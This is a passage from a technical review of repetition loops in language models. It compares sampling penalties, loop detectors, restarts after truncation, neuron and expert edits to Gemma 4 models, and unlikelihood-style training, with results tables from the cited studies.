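| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
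| 12 | 123 | 0% |

When the inserted punctuation mark was a semicolon, which is not a sequence breaker, DRY got the model out of all 2,843 loops. The two versions of each sentence differ only in that mark, so this is strong evidence that the breakers cause DRY's failures.

The same limit appeared when models wrote freely. In four sets of runs, DRY reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109. It removed every loop with a *g* of 8 or more, but loops with a *g* of 5 or less rose from 70 to 83, perhaps because some outputs that DRY steered out of one loop fell into another that it couldn't affect. Structured output has the most breakers, so DRY is least effective there, even though such output loops most.

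Simply removing the breakers isn't a good solution. It ended all the loops in the two models that Chen and Wang tested, but the share of valid JSON fell from 31.1% to 17.8% in one and from 26.7% to 11.1% in the other.

### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang's solution is to count how often a passage has recurred. Their count term looks for earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before the same candidate token, whether or not they include breakers. If there are *c* such places and *c* is at least 2, the penalty is

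$$d = 0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

It takes three copies of a ten-token loop to fill the 24 tokens. The penalty then reaches 0.8 after five copies, 7.2 after seven and 21.6 after eight. The largest penalty required for any of the eleven models was 37.6, which the count term exceeds after nine copies. The count term covers only the previous 4,096 tokens, which limits its size in principle, but the limit is far above what any loop of ordinary length requires.

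The count term can work alongside DRY's own rule, with the larger of the two penalties applying, or it can replace that rule. Chen and Wang call the first version DRY-C and the second count only. They tested all the versions on 1,800 structured outputs from five models and on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. They also ran two of the models 160 times each on tasks that require exact repetition, such as writing a chorus after every verse.

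| | Default | DRY | DRY-C | Count only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a loop, of 1,800 | 348 | 167 | 34 | 92 |
| Loops that ran to the limit | 319 | 150 | 0 | 1 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 49.2% |
| Correct copying, Qwen3-4B, of 160 | 126 | 29 | 18 | 76 |
| Correct copying, Llama-3.1-8B, of 160 | 120 | 17 | 10 | 62 |

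Both versions with the count term nearly eliminated loops that never end. A few loops still started under DRY-C, but in the two models that Chen and Wang examined most closely, they ended after a median of five or six repetitions. Some loops turned into near-copies instead. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of lines nearly identical to an earlier line rose from 8.9% under DRY to 12.2% under DRY-C. The share of outputs with either kind of repetition still fell, from 21.1% to 14.4%.

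### What DRY costs

The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 comes from DRY's own rule, which starts to act after a match of only two tokens. Derivations often reuse the same expressions, so the rule penalizes correct steps too. On one problem, Qwen3-4B with DRY correctly derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2), then gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its final answer. It ran out of tokens on 58 of the 85 problems that it solved by default but not with DRY. The count term did no measurable harm on its own, because it acts only on a third copy of a passage longer than 24 tokens, which is rare in a sound derivation.

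Weidmann and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy. Llama-3-70B solved 92.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. The multiplicative penalty lowered that to 88.4%, and the ban on repeating any four tokens lowered it to 81.2%. Their model was much larger than Chen and Wang's, and the problems were easier. On GSM8K, Chen and Wang's small models lost only 2.5 and 5.1 points. Weidmann and colleagues also limited DRY to the last 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang did the same, Qwen3-4B regained 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9.2 points below its default score. So DRY is probably safe for easy problems on a large model, but nobody has shown that it is safe for hard ones.

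DRY impairs copying because it is designed to prevent repeated passages. In ten further tasks, each record had to include the same note of more than 25 tokens. With the default settings, the two models scored 37.8% and 24.8%. With DRY, they scored zero on every task and began inserting extra spaces into the later copies, which changed the next token and so avoided the penalty. Using only the count term raised the scores to just 5.5% and 3.6%.

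The breakers do help with copying a chorus or a block of short lines, which contains so many newlines that DRY often doesn't penalize it. The count term did more harm than DRY on these blocks. Qwen3-4B copied them correctly in 12 of 40 attempts with DRY and in 2 with the count term alone.

DRY pushes a model to write new items. On the structured prompts, Llama produced 66.1% of the requested number of distinct items by default, 71.5% with DRY, 73.1% with DRY-C and 66.6% with the count term alone. But distinct items aren't necessarily correct. On 24 tasks in which the prompt fully determined the correct records, both models scored highest with no penalty. DRY lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3% to 18.6%, and the count term alone lowered it to 26.5%. Loops were rare on these tasks, so a penalty had little to fix.

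### Borrowing from file compression

Ginart and colleagues based their LZ penalty on a compression method by Lempel and Ziv, which shrinks a file by replacing repeated text with a pointer to the earlier copy. A pointer needs far fewer bits than a token that hasn't appeared recently. The penalty calculates how many bits each candidate would add to the compressed text, multiplies that by 0.15 and adds the result to the candidate's logit. Candidates that would continue a repetition add almost no bits, so their logits rise less than the others. The method compares the last 32 tokens with only the 512 before them.

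With this penalty, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 almost never looped on GPQA and AIME problems, even under greedy decoding, and their accuracy didn't drop. With the best settings of the multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures.

The LZ penalty can lower a repeated token's logit by at most 2.7 relative to any rival, because the adjustment ranges from about −1 to 17 bits and is multiplied by 0.15. By Chen and Wang's criterion, that can't free a model from a loop whose next token has a probability of 0.99, because that token's log-odds are 4.6 and greedy decoding would still choose it. The good results therefore suggest that the penalty mostly works early, while the model still has plausible alternatives. Liu and colleagues found that in most reasoning loops, the model has such alternatives at first and loses them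 later. Ginart and colleagues didn't test the penalty on loops that were already long, or on structured output, and they expect it to interfere when a user asks for repetition.

### Choosing a setting

Mathematics and code need to repeat earlier text exactly, so the safest choice for them is no penalty. If a model still loops on mathematics, the count term alone is the best-supported remedy. The count term isn't a standard option; Chen and Wang implemented it as a patch to llama.cpp and didn't test it on code. The LZ penalty is an alternative for long reasoning and has an implementation for SGLang, a program for serving models to many users.

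DRY is a reasonable default for stories, essays and chat. Prose has few breakers per sentence, and DRY removed all 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's loops on Chen and Wang's prose prompts. Readers also preferred its output.

DRY-C works best on long lists and data records with different contents. Adding a very mild multiplicative penalty of 1.05 to it raised Qwen3-4B's share of requested items from 38.2% to 46.8% and its share of valid JSON from 31.1% to 51.1%, still without any endless loops. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from the added penalty. The JSON figures come from only 45 outputs per model.

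If a program offers only the standard multiplicative penalty, it should be set to about 1.1 or lower for structured output and cover more than the last 64 tokens. With a penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-4B produced even more of the requested items, 52.9%, but 22 of its 360 outputs still looped until the limit. Defaults differ between programs. Ollama, which many people use to run models at home, sets the penalty to 1.1 by default.

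Every penalty tested did harm when the model had to copy text exactly, such as quotations, refrains and fixed notices. For such text, it is better to leave the scores unchanged and use an external check to stop the model if it gets stuck.

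## Detecting a loop early and restarting

A monitor, unlike a repetition penalty, does not affect generation until it detects a loop. The program can then stop the model, remove the repeated text or try again.

### Checks on the text

The simplest monitors use only the output. Van Strien tested three checks for people who have the saved text but no record of why the model stopped. The test used 749 pages that had hit the output limit, nearly all of them loops, and about 40,000 normal pages, all from the same leaderboard as the fox page.

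| Sign of a loop | Pages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least two outputs share the highest token count in the batch | 719 of 749 | 0 |
| The output comes within 8 tokens of the known limit | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| The last 500 characters compress to less than 30% of their size | 736 of 749 | 51 |

Repetitive text compresses well, and the end of the fox page shrank to 11.6% of its original size. Checking only the end helps because a model may transcribe most of a page correctly before it starts to loop.

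Some correct text also compresses well. The false alarms included tables with empty cells and an index from a 1907 bird book, which compressed to 23% of its original size because of its rows of dots. The check misses loops that contain a counter, because the changing numbers keep the text from compressing enough. Van Strien also chose the thresholds using the same pages the check was tested on, which makes the result look better than it is. On 7,650 outputs from other collections, the check found 392 of 412 loops but raised 75 false alarms, a rate of 1%, up from about 0.1%.

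A token count can show that the model ran out of space, but not whether it looped. In the newspaper run, most of the pages that reached the limit were just long. Pages like these need a higher limit, while a looped page needs another attempt or another model.

A program can also count n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words or tokens. Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed example in *CAST*, Warner Bros. Discovery's system for captioning television. The system looks for a phrase of up to 15 words that occurs at least six times in a row, usually along with a second sign, such as the phrase filling 70% of the transcript. The minimum of six avoids flagging normal speech such as "no no no".

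The check flagged 55 of 9,001 audio segments. The system normally uses greedy decoding, so it first transcribed the flagged segments again at higher temperatures, which produced text without a detectable loop for 37 of them. For the other 18, it looked for a point where it could split the audio and transcribe the halves separately. A transcript that passes the check can still be wrong, and Mishra and colleagues don't report how accurate the repaired segments were.

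The right threshold depends on how much normal output repeats. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) set its limit after an inspection of 100 speech transcripts, where no normal transcript had more than five repeated five-word sequences. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* requires heavy repetition in two consecutive 32-word windows, so one brief repeat doesn't count.

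Developers also need to make sure a check is running. The speech recogniser Whisper has a compression check in its own decoding code, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that vLLM, a common program for serving models, doesn't offer it.

For agents, a repeated action can be a better sign of a loop than repeated words. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. One agent counting clusters of servers searched three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found as visited, so each search returned the same server. Comparing the results matters because repeating a call is reasonable when the result might have changed.

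### Recognising a loop is easier than predicting one

Text checks can detect a loop only after the wording has started to repeat. Duan and colleagues instead trained classifiers to tell from a model's hidden states whether it was in a loop or reasoning normally. Even a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, was right about 99% of the time for most models. The lowest accuracy for any combination of model, classifier and type of loop was 95%.

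That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the hidden states in a verbatim loop barely change between cycles and so are easy to tell apart from those in normal reasoning. A simple text check could recognise most of the same loops. Predicting a loop is harder because the wording still varies before the loop starts. A model about to get stuck may also write much the same things as one about to find its mistake, since both write "Wait" and try again.

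To predict statement loops, Duan and colleagues used the linear classifier's score for each sentence *i*:

$$x_i = w^\top h_i + b$$

Here $h_i$ is the average of the sentence's hidden states in the last layer, and training sets *w* and *b*. A single high score means little, so they added up the scores with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The reference value *r* is the average score in normal responses. Scores above *r* raise the total, and scores below *r* lower it. The total never falls below zero, so a long normal stretch can't cancel out later high scores. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

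Suppose that *r* is −1, the threshold is 4 and the total has to stay above it for three sentences.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, *x* | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Total, *S* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

The total passes the threshold at sentence 6, and the alarm goes off at sentence 8.

On eight reasoning models, this method gave a warning before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of loops. These warnings came 37 to 51 sentences early on average, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The method also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the rule about several sentences in a row, it caught more loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

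The false alarms are a serious problem because loops are usually rare. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method caught 74% of loops but also flagged 24% of normal responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses were going to loop, it would flag 37 of them along with 228 normal responses, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. The false alarm rate may be lower on easier tasks, since the normal responses in the test came from problems chosen to cause loops.

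The false-alarm rate is also strangely high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold. For each model, they took the highest total among 50 normal responses and multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.5. A new response of the same kind should exceed the highest of 50 only about 2% of the time, even before the multiplication. Either the test responses differed from those 50, or the calibration was not done as described.

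### Why token probability is a poor warning sign

A monitor could avoid hidden states altogether and use the token probabilities that the model already produces. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) argue against one natural version of this in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*. It tracks how surprising each chosen token $w_t$ is compared with what the model's entropy $H_t$ would lead us to expect:

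$$D_t = \log p(w_t) + H_t$$

Under the model's own sampling, $\log p(w_t)$ averages $-H_t$, so $D_t$ averages zero whether the text is good or bad. In a loop, $D_t$ is also close to zero on almost every step, so the monitor's signal is weakest when the model is most certain to repeat itself. For example, if the loop's token has a probability of 0.999 and one other token has the rest, $D_t$ is about 0.007 when the model picks the loop's token.

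This argument rules out $D_t$, but not every use of probability. The raw probability of the top token rises in a loop, but it is also high in other text that is easy for the model to predict, so LoopGuard combines it with other signs.

Ettifouri and colleagues combine repeated n-grams with sudden rises in entropy to get an alarm score $a_t$ between 0 and 1, with most of the weight on repetition. They add it up in much the same way as Duan and colleagues:

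$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log(1 + \lambda(a_t - \mu_0))\big)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the score expected in healthy text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each score counts. Without the floor at zero, this total would be the logarithm of an e-process, a running product with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The guarantee requires the expected score to stay at or below $\mu_0$ at every step of a healthy response, and real text may not meet that condition. The floor weakens the guarantee further.

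The detector's results depended heavily on the choice of $\mu_0$. The first value, 0.15, was below the average score for healthy responses, and the alarm went off in 93% to 95% of all responses. The next value, 0.41, was the 90th percentile of scores in healthy text. With this value and a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B compressed to 4-bit weights, the detector caught 46% of failed responses, and 61% of its alarms were correct, compared with 38% if it had flagged responses at random. About 20% of healthy responses still set it off, although the nominal limit was 5%.

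When the alarm goes off, the controller deletes the last few tokens, adjusts the sampling and, after repeated alarms, inserts an instruction for the model to check its previous step. On 100 school maths problems, the 4-bit model's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, which could easily be chance, and the model used 28% more tokens. These results seem to come from the first version, which intervened almost everywhere, so they are weak evidence of how well the calibrated version works.

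Loops were also rare on these problems. Only 1 of the 100 ordinary 4-bit responses had a severe verbatim loop, yet 49% of the wrong answers reached the 2,048-token limit. Some of those responses may only have needed more tokens, and a loop detector would not help them.

### Cutting the repetition and continuing

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a simpler system, *Word Salad Chopper*, which waits until the model is clearly repeating itself. It works in three steps.

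1. The model writes its reasoning in chunks separated by blank lines. After each chunk, a linear classifier reads the hidden state of the token that ends it and estimates the probability that the chunk is repetition.
2. If that probability exceeds 0.5 for two long chunks in a row, or five short ones, the system stops the model and deletes the last chunk.
3. It adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and lets the model continue, usually for up to 4,000 tokens.

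To train the classifier, Xie and colleagues used a second model to find chunks that meant almost the same as an earlier one. They then labelled everything after the start of sustained repetition as repetitive. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier was right on 90% to 94% of chunks under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, its accuracy on AIME 2025 problems was only 78%.

Xie and colleagues call the model "self-aware" because its hidden states reveal the repetition. The classifier's success shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model can use it. The signal also comes late. In one response, the model wrote that its step-by-step addition gave 9997, and 46 chunks later it wrote almost the same thing again. The classifier's score for the second chunk was 0.00004. It reached 1.000 for a similar sentence 175 chunks after that.

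The table shows the results on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Tokens saved, greedy | Accuracy, greedy | Tokens saved, temperature 0.6 | Accuracy, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57% | 32.8% → 31.8% | 27% | 35.9% → 35.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54% | 45.0% → 42.4% | 14% | 43.4% → 43.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39% | 38.9% → 38.9% | 6% | 44.4% → 44.4% |

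On two sets of maths problems, greedy decoding used 25% to 48% fewer tokens with the system, and accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. The classifier adds at most 0.4% to the running time. So the system saves a lot of computation when a model loops often, but it hardly ever turns a looping response into a correct one.

The added sentence is still essential. When the 7-billion-parameter model stopped at the cut, its accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 89.8% to 78.2%. With the sentence and more tokens, accuracy returned to 89.7%. At least 11% of the responses must therefore have been on their way to a correct answer when they were cut off, so a program shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of failure.

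Duan and colleagues tested a blunter instruction, telling a looping model to conclude and give its answer. When they inserted it after the third repetition, 58% to 82% of responses finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. Inserting it at the early warning raised the rate for all eight models by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four more responses out of 50 for each model. They did not measure whether the answers were right.

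### When the cause is still there

Restarting from the same context with random sampling gives the model another draw from the same probabilities, so the benefit depends on how likely the model is to produce the step it missed. With greedy decoding, the restart produces the same output again.

Pipis and colleagues restarted OpenThinker3-1.5B on two problems, and restarting was much more promising on one than on the other. At the model's success rate on the divisibility problem, five independent restarts would have a 91% chance of getting past the contradiction at least once. On the letters problem, useful insights were so rare that ten restarts would have only an 18% chance of producing one.

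The restart point also matters. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 484 wrong answers from four reasoning models. In 89% of them, the model committed to an early mistake that its later checks failed to undo. These responses need not contain a loop, but they show that a cut can leave an early mistake in the text that is kept. The table shows how often restarted responses reached the right answer, by where they were cut.

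| Model | Before the predicted mistake | At a later attempt to check | At a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

A loop detector finds where the repetition starts, which may be long after the mistake that caused it. Nearly half of the mistakes occurred in the first fifth of the response. Cutting only the repeated text would leave the original mistake in the context, where it can keep misleading the model.

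Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict where the mistake was and how likely the response was to recover. When recovery looks unlikely, their system restarts from before the mistake and either raises the temperature or asks for a fresh derivation. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 4.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by less than 2 points for the 4- and 20-billion-parameter models. It fell by 1.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because the system sometimes cut reasoning that was nearly correct.

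Even with the cut in the best place, more than 80% of the restarts failed. A model that lacks a fact or can't carry out a step needs something a restart doesn't supply, such as a hint, a tool or a stronger model. Similarly, if the agent counting servers restarts without marking the server it has already found, its next search will return that server again.

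## Steering activations, editing weights and retraining

A restarted model has the same weights, so it can fall into the same loop again. Researchers have therefore also tried to change the model itself by adjusting its activations while it runs, editing a few of its weights, or training it further.

### What each change can show about the cause

Activation steering doesn't change the weights, so researchers can switch it on at any point in a response. If turning off a component just as a loop begins stops the loop, the component was probably helping to sustain it. Researchers also need to turn off random components of the same kind for comparison, because any disturbance can end a loop. They can test whether the component can start a loop by turning it up while the model is generating normal text.

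A weight edit makes the change permanent. It affects every token, including those long before a loop, so it can prevent loops as well as end them. This also makes success harder to interpret, because a small change early in a response can lead to different text, and the model may then never reach the place where it used to get stuck.

Retraining changes far more weights at once than editing does. If retraining works, it shows that a certain kind of training example can teach a model to avoid loops, but it reveals little about which components produced the loops.

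### Turning repetition features up and down

Single neurons are awkward to steer because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of directions called features:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so each feature tends to have one recognisable meaning. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations.

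In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders to look for features that cause repetition. They first gave three models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most. They then turned up the features in those layers one by one while the model answered questions, and scored the answers for repetition from 0 to 1, based on how many words occurred more than once. If the answers scored at least 0.4, they called the feature a repetition feature.

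The table shows the average scores on questions that ask for lists, with all of a layer's repetition features changed together.

| Model and layer | No change | Other features turned up | Repetition features turned up | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

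The increases were partly to be expected, because Yao and colleagues had selected these features for raising the score. The decreases are better evidence, because they played no part in the selection. But Yao and colleagues compared these features with others only when turning them up, so some of the decrease could come from disturbing the model. On everyday factual questions, where the answers repeated little to begin with, turning the features down changed the score by at most 0.03.

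It is also unclear whether the features have much to do with copying. Most of those found in more than one set of questions concerned names, times or mathematics. Amplifying a feature for names fills the text with names, which could raise the score without involving any mechanism that detects repetition. The score counts single words, so it doesn't distinguish loops from text that stays on one subject.

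Steering worked only slightly better than changing the sampling rule. On the list questions, steering lowered Gemma's score to 0.13, and sampling from the model's top few tokens lowered it to 0.14. GPT-2 scored 0.13 with either method. The difference was larger for Llama, which scored 0.13 with steering and 0.19 with sampling.

### Switching off repetition neurons by depth

Hiraoka and Inui had shown that switching off repetition neurons ends some loops. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* measured what else the model loses when they are off. The researchers switched off 250 repetition neurons at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, from the first, middle or last fifth of the layers.

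They then tested the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They gave it ten strings, labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern such as XHXH and "Bar" if they didn't, and had it label another one. Across five versions of this task, switching off early neurons lowered the share of patterned strings the model recognised by at most 2 percentage points. Switching off middle neurons lowered it by 2 to 7 points, and switching off late ones lowered it by 38 to 68. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads lowered it even more, by 53 to 77 points.

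Part of this loss comes from a change in bias. The model got better at labelling strings without a pattern, which shows that it had become more inclined to answer "Bar". The translation results are harder to explain this way. On translations into English, intervening on the late neurons lowered BLEU by 3.6 to 12 points, compared with less than one point for the middle neurons. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

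Switching off the late neurons at the start of a loop reduced repetition by up to 40%. Switching off the middle neurons also reduced repetition and did much less harm to other abilities, so the researchers recommend that instead. The late neurons seem to be involved in both loops and useful copying, which would explain why switching them off does so much harm.

### Searching for neurons in Gemma 4

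Steering requires special software that intervenes whenever the model runs. Lazaridis and colleagues wanted an edited model that people could use like any other, so they changed the weights of four Gemma 4 models. They began with eight prompts asking for lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of the television series *The Wire*. Each model answered each prompt with eight random seeds, both with and without writing out its reasoning first, which gave 128 responses per model of up to 1,536 tokens each.

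The detector flagged a verbatim loop if the response ended in at least three copies of a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens. It flagged a soft loop if four list items in a row were identical apart from their numbering. People checked 81 responses without seeing the detector's results. They agreed with 88% of its flags, and it had flagged 82% of the responses they judged repetitive.

To find candidates for editing, the researchers took a response that had looped. They switched off each layer's attention or feed-forward part in turn and recorded how the probability of the loop's next token changed. Within a promising layer, they gave each neuron *n* an attribution score:

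$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position *p*, and *t* is the loop's token. The derivative measures how fast the token's log-probability rises as the activation increases. The score is the product of the activation and the derivative with the sign reversed, and it estimates how much the log-probability would change if the activation were set to zero. A negative score therefore means that the neuron promotes the loop. For example, if a neuron's activation at one position is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, its score there is −0.6, so setting the activation to zero should cut the token's probability to about 55% of its previous value.

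The score is only an estimate, because a derivative describes small changes and silencing a neuron can be a large change. So the researchers tried edits on the top candidates and counted loops in complete responses. They could set a neuron's output weights to zero, make them larger or smaller, or reverse their sign so that the neuron suppressed what it had promoted.

### One neuron in E2B and 1,062 in 31B

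E2B, the smallest model, got stuck almost entirely on constellations. Setting its three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 to zero reduced its loops from 13 to 4. The four remaining loops settled on other constellations, which suggests other neurons could take over. Reversing the sign of a single neuron removed all 13 loops.

That neuron is in layer 10, but the first test had implicated layers 13 to 15. In a loop on the constellation Scorpius, the model gave the first part of the name a probability of 0.99997. Switching off parts of layers 13 to 15 brought this close to zero, while silencing the layer-10 neuron changed it by less than 0.0001. Yet editing neurons in layers 13 to 15 didn't prevent loops, and editing them at layer 15 made the model settle on another constellation.

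Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that the neuron's effect is tiny at any one position but builds up over hundreds of tokens. That is possible, but the test could hardly have detected a larger effect. When a word's probability is already 0.99997, lowering it by 0.0001 would more than quadruple the combined probability of all other words. The neuron could matter much more earlier, while the model still has several plausible answers.

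The 31B model needed a much larger edit. It tended to get stuck on "The Detail" when listing episodes of *The Wire* and on "The Message" when listing episodes of *Firefly*. The researchers ranked its neurons separately for each prompt, then silenced the top 1,000 for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire*. Only 38 neurons were on both lists, so the edit silenced 1,062 in total. Silencing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts hardly helped, as 9 to 11 of 64 responses still looped with reasoning turned on, compared with 13 before. Even within one layer, different loops relied largely on different neurons.

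The 26B model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router chose three experts for fewer than 6% of tokens before a loop and for over 60% of tokens inside it. The researchers disabled those three of the model's 3,840 experts.

Larger models do not necessarily spread the cause of a loop over more neurons. E4B is larger than E2B but needed only three neurons, and a single expert contains many neurons. The researchers also stopped at the smallest edit they found, so a smaller one might exist for 31B.

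### Testing the edits on new responses

An edit chosen because it removes loops from one set of responses may not work on others. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore finalized their choices before testing them with new seeds on six new prompts. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses.

| Model | Edit | Loops while searching, of 128 | Loops in the new test, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
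| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The E2B edit in the table also strengthens a second neuron, which reduced the harm to other benchmarks. In the new test, the one-neuron version reduced loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five responses but causing three new loops. With either version, 81 responses finished, down from 90. With reasoning turned on, lists from the two-neuron version had 13 fewer distinct items on average.

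Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the old ones. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model, edited or not, looped on either. The test therefore shows that the edits still work when the wording and seed change, but not that they help with unfamiliar lists.

### Random edits and unstable rankings

The researchers also made five random edits to each model, each matching the chosen edit in layer, size and type. The table shows the share of responses that looped in the new test.

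| Model | Reasoning | No edit | Random edits, average | Chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Off | 12.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| E2B | On | 0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| E4B | Off | 18.8% | 17.1% | 0% |
| E4B | On | 18.8% | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| 26B | Off | 8.3% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 26B | On | 10.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 31B | Off | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 31B | On | 27.1% | 17.5% | 6.3% |

The chosen edit worked better than all five random edits for E4B in both modes, E2B without reasoning and 31B with reasoning, so the selected neurons matter more in these cases than others in the same layer. For 26B, disabling three random experts worked about as well as disabling the three that had become very active in the loop. Those three may have been responding to the loop without sustaining it. E2B with reasoning and 31B without reasoning had no loops to remove.

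Random edits were followed by fewer loops in six of the eight rows. This may be chance, since each row has only 48 unedited responses. Another possible explanation is that a response is already close to avoiding the loop, so almost any change can prevent it.

The attribution scores were a poor guide to the cause of the loops. When the researchers repeated the analysis on six looping responses from each of E4B and 31B, the layer with the strongest signal was never the one they had edited. For two loops on the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. The method supplied candidates, but the researchers chose which neurons to edit mainly by testing them on complete responses. The edits are evidence that certain neurons influence loops, but they do not show that anyone has found the circuit that produces loops.

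### Why larger models keep correcting themselves

With higher token limits, the two smaller models nearly always finished, but the larger ones often didn't. The edits mainly changed how the larger models got stuck. The table covers 48 reasoning runs per row on three difficult lists, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and no repetition penalty.

| Model | Verbatim loop | Soft loop | Still correcting itself at the limit | Finished |
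|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 6 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |

Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models can't recall the facts precisely enough. Without the edit, the models' repeated attempts at an episode title often turn into a verbatim loop. The edit makes that less likely but doesn't supply the title, so the models keep expressing doubt in different words.

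Missing facts can't fully explain the endless correction. The smaller models have presumably memorized fewer episode titles, yet they finished at least 46 of their 48 long runs. They may continue after a wrong title without correcting it. If so, endless correction requires both missing facts and a strong tendency to check.

The edit also made 31B less likely to complete the list of constellations. With the shorter limit, the unedited model completed it in five of eight runs, after first checking the end of the alphabet and noting that there were no names under W, X, Y or Z. The edited model completed it in only one run. In the others, it skipped this check and corrected itself endlessly. The unedited model evidently knew the names, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain this failure.

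The researchers had a similar problem when they tried to remove the self-correction by disabling the experts in 26B that were most active during it. Late verbatim loops disappeared, but the model began to loop on a list of Pokémon in five of eight runs. Ordinary checking probably uses some of the same experts.

Adding a repetition penalty of 1.15 to the edits raised the number of finished runs to 32 for 26B and 20 for 31B. The unedited models finished 29 and 18 with the same penalty, so most of the improvement came from the penalty, which is risky for code and other repetitive formats.

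### Early attempts to train loops away

Standard training raises the probability of the correct next token but does nothing specific about repeated ones. Welleck et al. (2020), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

*C* contains the tokens that have already appeared, except the correct next one. The penalty for a token is 0.69 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.99. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a second version that works on the model's own text. The model continues a passage, and training penalises every token that belongs to a repeated sequence.

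The first version penalises any earlier word, including ones that good text needs again. Xu and colleagues, who had measured self-reinforcement by pasting repeated sentences into the context, developed a method called DITTO that targets whole sentences instead. They filled training examples with copies of one sentence and taught the model to make each copy less likely than the last. For each token, the loss is

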